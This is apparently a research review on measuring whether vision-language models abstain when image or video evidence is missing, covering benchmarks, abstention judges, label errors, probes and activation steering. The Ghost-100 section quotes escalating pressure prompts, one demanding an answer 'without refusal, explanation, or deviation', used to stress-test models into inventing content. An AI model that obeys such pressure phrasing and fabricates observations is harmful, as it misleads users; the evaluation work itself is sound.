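The same control is useful for measures of confidence. VAUQ hides the most important regions of an image and checks how much the model's uncertainty rises, which should work better than hiding regions at random. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried both with Gemma 4 12B, using the scores to separate low-quality photographs from clear ones. The AUROC was 0.79 with no mask, 0.85 with random masks and 0.87 with VAUQ's masks, so most of the gain did not depend on which regions were hidden. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), which tests medical models, builds the control into its measure. Its score is the drop in the model's preference for the original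 answer when a mask covers the evidence, minus the drop when a matched mask covers something else.

A high abstention rate on altered images is hard to interpret without a control for the alteration itself. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) masked the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, for a diagnosis. The model gave a diagnosis in 88 percent of cases. When the prompt told it to describe the image first, it abstained in 72 percent. Masking an equal area of healthy skin instead would show how much of the increase in abstention was due to the missing lesion and how much to the visible mask.

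### Strength and realism

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of their blur, noise and other visual effects by eye, looking through batches of 150 images for levels where the damage was visible but the content still recognizable. They did not measure how many of the damaged images people could still use. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about object attributes in CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. Turning a fifth of the pixels black or white changed a right answer to a wrong one on 41 percent of the questions, while cutting the brightness to a fifth did so on 10 percent. This does not show that noise is more harmful than darkness, because different levels of the two effects could reverse the order.

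Solarization, which inverted almost every pixel value, had the highest rate, at 56 percent. But inverting an image changes its colors, so the original answer to a question about color may no longer be right, as Wang and colleagues also warn.

A tester can set the strength of the blur by checking what people can still read. For the shop door, the tester can blur the Sunday line in steps and ask five people for the closing time at each step. If nobody can read it at one level and everybody can at another, those two levels give an unanswerable item and an answerable one that look similar. The levels in between show whether the model begins to abstain at about the point where people begin to fail.

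Very small edits are a useful way to check that a measure of uncertainty does not respond to every change. Wang and colleagues recompressed images, trimmed 2.5 percent from each side or changed the brightness by 10 percent, and made similarly harmless changes to the wording of questions. Uncertainty rose about as often as it did when they asked the original question again, so their measures passed this check.

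In a customer's photograph, a thumb over the lens, glare on the glass or bad framing is more likely to hide the line than a neat gray rectangle. VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, includes real cases. On 150 of its photographs that at least four of five annotators had marked as poor in quality, Gemma 4 12B declined to answer 71 percent of the questions and InternVL3.5-8B declined 8 percent, compared with 3 and 1 percent on clear photographs. Some of the poor photographs may still show the answer, so these rates are not scores. A tester can compare them with the models' abstention rates on artificially blurred photographs. If the models rank in a different order, the artificial blur is a poor substitute for real flaws.

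Blank and wrong images are more realistic than they look. An upload can fail, or a hospital's software can attach another patient's scan.

### Counting abstentions

A keyword search for "cannot" or "unclear" will count "The sign is unclear, but it closes at 5 pm" as an abstention. Searching replies for the exact text of the right answer also causes errors, since it misses numbers written as words. Wang and colleagues calculated that this method would have given Qwen2.5-VL-7B 12.7 percent on counting questions, when its real accuracy was 98.7 percent.

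Language-model judges do better, but they err in different directions:

- In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a detector that combined keywords with a model judge found 43 abstentions in 100 replies, where most human annotators saw 33. It wrongly flagged 13 replies, mostly because they hedged at length before giving a definite answer, and missed 3.
- In *AbstentionBench* (2025), one judge was right about 94 percent of the replies it called abstentions but found only 75 percent of the real ones.
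- In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a judge disagreed with the human majority on only 4 of 200 replies, all of them false alarms. The researchers had reviewed its verdicts over several rounds and written guidelines for each type of case.

These errors can be partly corrected. If a judge catches a share *s* of real abstentions and wrongly flags a share *f* of other replies, a model with a true abstention rate *a* will appear to have the rate

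*s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

For the detector that found 43 abstentions, *s* is 30/33, or 91 percent, and *f* is 13/67, or 19 percent. A model that never abstained but hedged as much as the others would therefore appear to abstain 19 percent of the time. Both rates depend on how a model writes, so the tester needs a hand-labeled sample from each model.

Judges also need to know which image the model received. If the model accurately describes the wrong photograph, a judge who sees only the text may think the description is made up. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge a caption of the image the model received and checked its verdicts against 420 human labels. Some replies were hard even for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 replies to wrong images from the same field, but on only 13 of 140 replies to black images.

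### What bad labels do to the scores

Suppose 10 percent of the items marked "unanswerable" can still be answered. A perfect model answers those and abstains on the rest, so it scores 90 percent, while a model that always abstains scores 100 percent.

More generally, let *e* be the share of bad items, *u* the model's abstention rate on the truly unanswerable items and *b* its abstention rate on the bad ones. The measured rate is

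(1 − *e*) × *u* + *e* × *b*.

With *e* at 10 percent, a model that abstains on 95 percent of the truly unanswerable items and half of the bad ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5 percent, slightly above the perfect model. Two models that are equally good on the truly unanswerable items can differ by as much as *e*, here 10 points, solely because they treat the bad ones differently. A gap smaller than that is weak evidence that one model is better, even on a large test, because adding items reduces random error but not this error.

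The answerable twins give a rough estimate of *b*, so the tester can solve for *u*. The estimate is probably too low, because the evidence in a bad item is usually harder to find than in an intact photograph.

The tester also has to estimate *e*, usually by having people review a sample. If they find 10 bad items in a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. If they find none, it could still be as high as about 3 percent. MM-AQA's reviewers confirmed 98 percent of its unanswerable labels in their samples, so a perfect model would score at most about 98 percent.

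Label errors have changed the rankings on at least one widely used test. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the labels of POPE, the yes/no test of object hallucination, and found more errors among the questions labeled "yes" than among those labeled "no". Correcting the labels considerably changed the models' F1 ranking. On POPE's random version, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models.

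Computed labels can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues generated 600 questions from the exact descriptions that come with CLEVR's scenes. They dropped the 138 that a later check flagged, including 21 whose answers contradicted the scene and 93 that referred to "the" object when several objects fitted the description.

### Ghost-100

Another approach is to generate pictures in which the target was never there. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) introduces Ghost-100, a set of 800 computer-generated images in eight categories of 100. Three categories show a name badge or similar item that is blurred, blank or filled with gibberish. Three show a clock or display with no readable time. In the other two, the scene suggests an object that is absent, such as a microphone in front of a speaker.

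Generated images have no original photograph that a model could have memorized and no mask that it could detect, but the image generator may not follow its instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked every image with two yes/no questions and confirmed 717 of the 800. All the images of misleading analog clocks passed, but only 79 percent of the digital displays and 78 percent of the scenes in which a person's actions suggest an object did. A failed image may still be unanswerable, because an object scene also fails if it gives too little hint that the object should be there. The published results include all 800 images, so up to about 10 percent of the items may be faulty, if the checker was right. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. The test also lacks matching answerable versions of the images.

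Jiang and colleagues asked nine open models about each image at five levels of pressure. For a badge, the level 1 prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, the level 2 prompt politely asks for a transcription, and the level 5 prompt demands the name at once "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". They used a set of rules to count how often a model invented an answer, and separately had GPT-4o-mini rate each reply from 1 (declines) to 5 (asserts the target with several invented details).

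| Model | Invented answers, levels 1 and 5 | Average severity, levels 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 39%, 64% | 2.80, 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23%, 42% | 2.39, 2.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21%, 38% | 2.01, 2.73 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.5%, 0.1% | 1.05, 1.00 |

Pressure usually increased both measures, but not steadily. Gemma-4-E4B invented answers for 13.5 percent of the images at pressure level 3 but for almost none at level 5. Several models almost never claimed that an absent object was present, yet often made up names and times.

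The levels differ in more than tone. Level 1 for badges and clocks is a yes/no question about visibility, so much of the rise from level 1 may come from asking for a transcription. For absent objects, levels 4 and 5 tell the model to answer "present" when unsure, which changes the decision rule. Comparing levels 2 to 5 on badges and clocks is fairer, although level 5 forbids the reply that the test counts as correct. At level 5, one model withheld the name on a badge for privacy reasons. The scoring rules count that as a success, although the reply doesn't indicate that the name was unreadable.

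Jiang and colleagues also conclude that a model's rate of invention doesn't determine how severe its inventions are, so a model may invent rarely but boldly, or often but tentatively. The idea is sensible, but their averages support it only weakly. Seven of the nine models rank in the same order on both measures. The exceptions are Gemma-4-E4B and InternVL2.5-8B, and the figures for both have problems. InternVL2.5-8B has an invention rate of 14.4 percent and an average severity of 1.13. If the judge had rated all those inventions at 3 or above, the threshold for a hallucination on its scale, the average would be at least 1 + 0.144 × 2, or 1.29. The two graders must therefore have disagreed about many replies. The paper's text also gives a conflicting invention rate for this model, 3.4 percent. For Gemma-4-E4B, the listed average rate of 2.05 percent is impossible, because three of its five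 levels alone contribute 3.0 percentage points to the average.

The severity average includes replies with no invented content, which score 1 or 2, so it rises whenever a model invents more often. Averaging only over the invented answers would separate severity from frequency.

### VLM-UQBench and the noise of asking again

VLM-UQBench tests whether measures of uncertainty rise when the evidence gets worse, using both real photographs and artificial changes. The photographs come from the public training portion of VizWiz, which models may have seen. They are divided into four sets of 150: clear items, poor images, invalid or subjective questions, and questions that the image does not settle. The last set contains 28 duplicates, so the total is 572 distinct items.

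For the artificial part, Wang and colleagues took clear items from VizWiz and two other collections and applied seven kinds of change to the image, five to the question and three to how the two matched. They asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed. A natural summary is the share of items whose answers disagree more after the change. Even if a change had no effect, this would probably happen for some items, because answers vary anyway, but for fewer than half, because ties count as no rise.

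They therefore measured that variation directly by splitting the ten answers to each unaltered item in half and counting how often the second half showed more disagreement than the first. Across all items, this happened 45 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the model. They counted a change as having an effect only if its rate was clearly above the matching rate for unaltered items. Each setting below combines one kind of change, one set of questions and one of four models.

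| What changed | Settings | Above the noise of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 168 | 117 (70%) |
| Question | 120 | 61 (51%) |
| Match between image and question | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Total | 328 | 194 (59%) |

So in about four out of ten settings, uncertainty rose no more than it could have from asking again. Fewer settings passed a stricter comparison, in which the researchers collected ten new answers to each unaltered item and required an effect whichever set of answers they used as the baseline. Of the 328 settings, 153 passed, including only 7 of the 40 that changed the match.

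The weak result for the match between image and question may be due to bad test items. GPT-4o had rewritten many of the questions to make them ambiguous, and nobody had checked the rewrites. Wang and colleagues then edited CLEVR questions so that several objects were certain to fit the description. With two of the models, the share of items with higher uncertainty was 28 percentage points above the share for a harmless edit, so the measures could detect real ambiguity.

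They also warn about answer length. With Gemma 4 12B, reply length in words separated poor photographs from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.87, better than the 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model had declined to answer most questions about the poor photographs, and the difference in length largely reflected those refusals. After the researchers controlled for length, the best measure based on repeated answers reached only 0.67. A tester who reports that a confidence measure detects missing evidence should therefore also report how well answer length alone detects it.

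## Whether abstaining shows that a model knows its limits

Suppose a model passes every control. It abstains when a gray rectangle covers the Sunday hours and answers "4 pm" when the same rectangle covers the Saturday hours instead. The claim that the model knows what it cannot see could mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Caution: the model abstains more often when the evidence is missing | Abstention rates on unanswerable items and their answerable twins |
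| Internal signal: the network's activations differ according to whether the evidence is there | A probe that still works on kinds of missing evidence it was not trained on |
| Use: that signal affects whether the model answers | An experiment that changes the signal and leaves the input alone |

A model can have an internal signal that its answer may be wrong and still give that answer. It can also abstain for a reason unrelated to the evidence, such as a phrase in the prompt.

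### Confidence that barely reacts to damage

A model that tracks its own evidence should become less confident as the image gets worse. Du, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (CVPR 2026) by adding more and more noise to the part of the image that held the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence hardly changed.

The paper's confidence figure is calculated from token probabilities. At each step of the reply, the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the *k* most likely next tokens are averaged, and these averages are then averaged over the whole reply. With *k* = 2, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split gives 2.31, so a higher number means the model favors one token more strongly. (The paper says the reverse at one point, but its training method and examples treat higher as more confident.)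 The figure covers every word of the reply, including the reasoning, so it is only a loose measure of confidence in the final answer.

The remedy is reinforcement learning on 1,936 questions, each with an original image and a noisy copy. Besides the usual reward for a right answer, the model earns

α tanh(β(*C* − *C*′)) ± *C*<sub>norm</sub>,

where *C* and *C*′ are its confidence on the original and the noisy copy, and α and β are constants. *C*<sub>norm</sub> is a rescaled version of *C*, which training adds if the answer is right and subtracts if it is wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Math-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. For scale, an example in the paper labels a confidence of 15.2 low and 17.3 high.

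| Alteration | Change in confidence, before and after training | ECE, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0.65, 0.62 |
| Noise | −0.32, −1.39 | 0.66, 0.64 |
| Occlusion | −0.24, −1.13 | 0.66, 0.65 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09, −1.29 | 0.65, 0.64 |
| Mosaic | +0.11, −0.86 | 0.65, 0.63 |

Training made the model's confidence respond to image damage, including three kinds absent from the training pairs. Calibration improved little, and AUROC on unaltered images rose only from 0.55 to 0.59. Training also rewards any drop in confidence on the noisy copy, whether or not the noise hid what was needed to answer the question. The model may therefore have learned to be less confident whenever a picture looks damaged. Adding the same amount of noise to an irrelevant region would test this.

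### Using the reaction to diagnose an error

Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, found a similar insensitivity in 58,440 replies from four open models to questions from HallusionBench, POPE, VizWiz and VSR, a test of spatial relations. For each reply, they measured three reactions:

- *V* is how much the answer and its confidence change when the image is blurred, cropped, darkened or noisy.
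- *L* is the confidence with a blank image divided by the confidence with the real one, capped at 1.
- *A* is how unstable the answer is when the prompt asks for a recheck of the image or, in VSR, reverses a relation such as "left of".

The average *L* was between 0.91 and 1 for every combination of model and test. The answers were less stable, staying the same without the image in 38 to 97 percent of cases. Models often changed their answer when the image was removed and were about as confident in the new answer as in the original.

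The three reactions together helped a classifier identify what kind of error a model had made, if any. Compared with confidence alone, they raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.77 on HallusionBench and from 0.71 to 0.82 on VizWiz, but only from 0.722 to 0.724 on VSR. The pooled AUROC of 0.95 over all four tests is less informative, because each error type comes mostly from one test.

When Prakash and colleagues used the same reactions to decide whether a model should answer, the results got worse. Plain confidence separated Qwen3-VL's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81, and the best of three formulas that included the reactions managed 0.73. The other three models also lost ground. One of the formulas is

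*c* × (1 − max(*V*, *L*, *A*)),

where *c* is the confidence. Since *L* is nearly always close to 1, this multiplies confidence by almost zero. An answer with an *L* of 0.98 gets twice the score of an equally confident one with 0.99, although the difference means very little.

The paper concludes that researchers should use such reactions to diagnose errors before using them to decide when a model should abstain. That is sound advice about these three formulas, but a trained formula might do better. The paper assigns all errors on POPE to one type, so identifying the type there seems to amount to telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained classifier did that slightly better with the reactions (0.84) than with confidence alone (0.82).

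The diagnoses do not reveal causes either. When the researchers deliberately ruined the visual input, the wording or the link between them, the matching reaction changed the most in only 18 of 48 checks, so a high *L* does not prove that a model answered from memory. Choosing a correction to suit the diagnosis did not help overall. Accuracy was 75.9 percent with matched corrections, 75.7 percent with one general prompt and 76.6 percent with no correction.

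### TRAPSBench

All three claims appear in *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), which uses a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of items. Each pair has an answerable "control" and an unanswerable "void".

| Kind | Pairs | Why the void item has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 202 | A wall hides the outcome |
| Chaotic | 500 | The video stops before an unpredictable process ends, such as a die tumbling down steps |
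| Ill-posed, occlusion scenes | 202 | The video is intact, but the question asks for a detail that nobody could observe |
| Ill-posed, chaotic scenes | 500 | The video is intact, but the question has a false premise, such as that a color has a weight |

The score, called PECS (Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score), is

accuracy on controls × max(0, abstention rate on voids − abstention rate on controls).

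A model scores 0 if it always abstains or never abstains. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 16 models under the standard prompt, at 0.292. It answered 63 percent of the controls correctly and abstained on 49 percent of the voids and 1.5 percent of the controls. (Multiplying these averages gives 0.30, because the official score averages the four kinds of item.) Even perfect abstention would have given this model only 0.63, because accuracy is one of the terms multiplied to get the score. The low score therefore reflects mistakes about physics as well as a failure to abstain.

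The standard prompt is not neutral, because it tells the model it is part of a robot whose decisions depend on the model's output, and it asks for a final answer. A "guided" version adds one sentence telling the model to reply "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. With that version, the best score rose to 0.568, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget.

In an earlier version of the test, the median model abstained about 4 times as often on ill-posed questions as on videos with missing evidence. Human reviewers later found that this version's 226 occlusion pairs used only 147 different control clips, and they corrected 22 pairs and dropped 24. Using the corrected results where they exist lowers the ratio to about 3, though this mixes runs made months apart. Much of the difference comes from obviously absurd questions, such as "What is the weight of the red color?" On the corrected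 occlusion scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained about equally often when a wall hid the outcome (36 percent) and when the question asked for an unobservable detail (35 percent). How obvious the problem is may matter more than whether it lies in the video or the question.

### Could the probe be reading the alteration?

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the models detect that evidence is missing but fail to express it. They rely mainly on probes trained on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell voids from controls. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of item can't support this conclusion. It scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 from the network's first layer because a video with a wall looks different from one without.

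The researchers therefore trained each probe on one kind of item and tested it on another. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. They hardly changed when the researchers used only voids that the model had answered, so the probe was not merely detecting that the model was about to abstain.

Probes trained on ill-posed questions also separated altered videos from controls, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.86. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that probes just recognize the visual alterations. Both videos in an ill-posed pair are identical, so a probe trained on these pairs cannot have learned to recognize a wall or a shortened clip.

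Two details weaken this evidence. First, the researchers report the best of 37 layers for each transfer, and they chose it using the labels of the test items. Every void video differs visibly from its control, so even an irrelevant probe may separate them by accident, in the right order at some layers and the wrong order at others. Choosing the best layer favors these accidental successes, so 0.5 is too low a baseline. Second, some of the best results come from very early layers. Two transfers from ill-posed questions to occlusion videos peaked at layer 2, and one of the strongest transfers in a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, peaked at layer 1. Probes at such early layers could at least as plausibly be detecting a superficial difference as a judgment about evidence.

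A video with a wall that, like the rectangle over the Saturday hours, hides nothing important would help show whether a probe detects missing evidence or walls. The probe should group that video with the controls if it detects missing evidence, and with the voids if it detects walls.

### Changing the signal

A probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, Pramono and colleagues computed a "void direction" by subtracting the average activations on controls from those on voids. They then added this direction to the model's activations on answerable videos and subtracted it on unanswerable ones. Each test used a direction computed from one kind of item on a different kind.

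| Model and prompt | Abstains on controls, before and after adding | Abstains on voids, before and after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 0%, 1% | 10%, 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, guided | 11%, 54% | 67%, 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, standard | 3%, 17% | 47%, 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, guided | 25%, 39% | 78%, 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, standard | 13%, 50% | 41%, 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, guided | 16%, 50% | 52%, 34% |

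The size of the disturbance cannot fully explain why the model abstains. In Qwen3-VL-8B under the guided prompt, adding directions from the occlusion scenes raised abstention on controls to 75 percent, while adding equally large directions from the chaotic scenes raised it only to 15 percent. Subtracting the direction also suppressed abstentions that the model would have made by itself, so the direction affects a process involved in ordinary abstention.

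Under the standard prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B almost never abstained, no matter how hard the researchers pushed it. They interpret this as a gate at the output that blocks abstention and that the guided prompt opens. The gate is only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so it doesn't explain why models in general fail to abstain.

Other results also count against the theory that models have doubts and only fail to express them. In the corrected rerun, permission to abstain did not raise Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate on occlusion videos, which stayed at 11 percent under the guided prompt. The steering experiments come from the older evaluation, where the model already abstained on 46 percent of such videos under that prompt. The wrong answers also fit the theory poorly. In samples of about 100 failures from each of six models, 87 to 99 percent described something that was not in the video. Gemini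 2.5 Pro, for example, gave the times at which a hidden object hit a wall and rebounded. A model that invents an observation may have left out a doubt, or it may never have detected that anything was missing. Among the models that showed their reasoning, 17 to 24 percent of the failures included a doubt that the final answer did not reflect.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Research on text models gives a more detailed picture of how a network can contain a warning and still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the model writes its first word, they compare the scores it gives to possible openings:

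margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention.

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering, and the margin's sign matched the model's full reply 97.6 percent of the time. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable ones.

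To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, once with pressure on every gate to open and once with pressure to shut. The components whose gates did not yield to the pressure form the circuit, typically about 5 percent of the total. Those that promote answering tend to act earlier in the network. Those that promote abstaining act later, and their effect is often too weak to reverse the result.

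Disabling the abstention components turned 17 percent of decisions from abstaining to answering and 8 percent the other way, so these components do affect whether the models abstain. Strengthening them by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30 to 20 percent but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32 to 42 percent. The total of these two errors hardly changed, which suggests that amplification makes a model answer less often without making it better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

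The network contains better information than the margin reflects. A small program trained to read each component's contribution separately made the right decision 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the margin, and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32 to 13 percent. The program may have achieved some of that gain by learning how the tests construct their unanswerable questions, because the improvement shrank to about 7 points on two new sets. Nguyen and colleagues did not test images, so it is unknown whether a masked photograph triggers the same sequence.

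### A trained style or a judgment about evidence

A skeptic can argue that many abstentions are a style of reply that models learned in training and that prompts turn on and off. Changing the prompt raised abstention on MM-AQA and altered how often models invented answers on Ghost-100. Some steering experiments also support this view. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), adding an "unanswerable" direction to text models made them abstain on 97 percent of unanswerable questions and 95 percent of answerable ones. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and harmful requests. Steering with one also changed abstention in the other cases, so these experiments probably control, in part, a general tendency to decline.

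That tendency is probably not the only factor. When the researchers reversed the direction in the 2025 experiment, the models still abstained on 19 percent of unanswerable questions but only 2 percent of answerable ones. Hasanov and colleagues also conclude from their steering results that no single universal signal controls abstention.

Prompts provide a more direct test, because a prompt that only changes a model's style should hardly change *d*′, which measures how well the model separates answerable from unanswerable items. The table gives *d*′ for the corrected TRAPSBench results on occlusion. Each pair of percentages shows the abstention rate on voids, then on controls.

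| Model | Standard prompt | Guided prompt | *d*′, standard and guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 22%, 4% | 89%, 7% | 1.0, 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 11%, 1% | 83%, 3% | 1.0, 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12%, 4% | 58%, 36% | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11%, 2% | 11%, 3% | 0.8, 0.7 |

The skeptical explanation fits Gemma, which abstained more often but got hardly any better at choosing when. It does not fit Gemini or GPT-5 Pro, whose extra abstentions were almost all on the videos with missing evidence. Both models could have been reacting to the wall in those videos, but a rule as simple as "abstain when something blocks the view" cannot also explain Gemini's results on the chaotic videos, which have no wall. Its abstention rate on those rose from 10 to 93 percent, while staying below 4 percent on their controls.

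No one can run the causal experiments on Gemini or GPT-5 Pro without access to their internals, so the strongest evidence about mechanisms comes from different models than the strongest evidence of selective abstention. Even for the open models, steering shows only that a direction can produce or suppress abstention, not that missing evidence normally acts through it. Activation patching could test this, but Pramono and colleagues leave it to future work. For the shop door, a tester would run the model on the intact photograph and on one with the Sunday hours masked, then copy selected activations from the masked run into the intact one. If the model then abstained, but did not when the copied activations came from a photograph with the Saturday hours masked, the absence of the Sunday hours would be affecting the decision through those activations.
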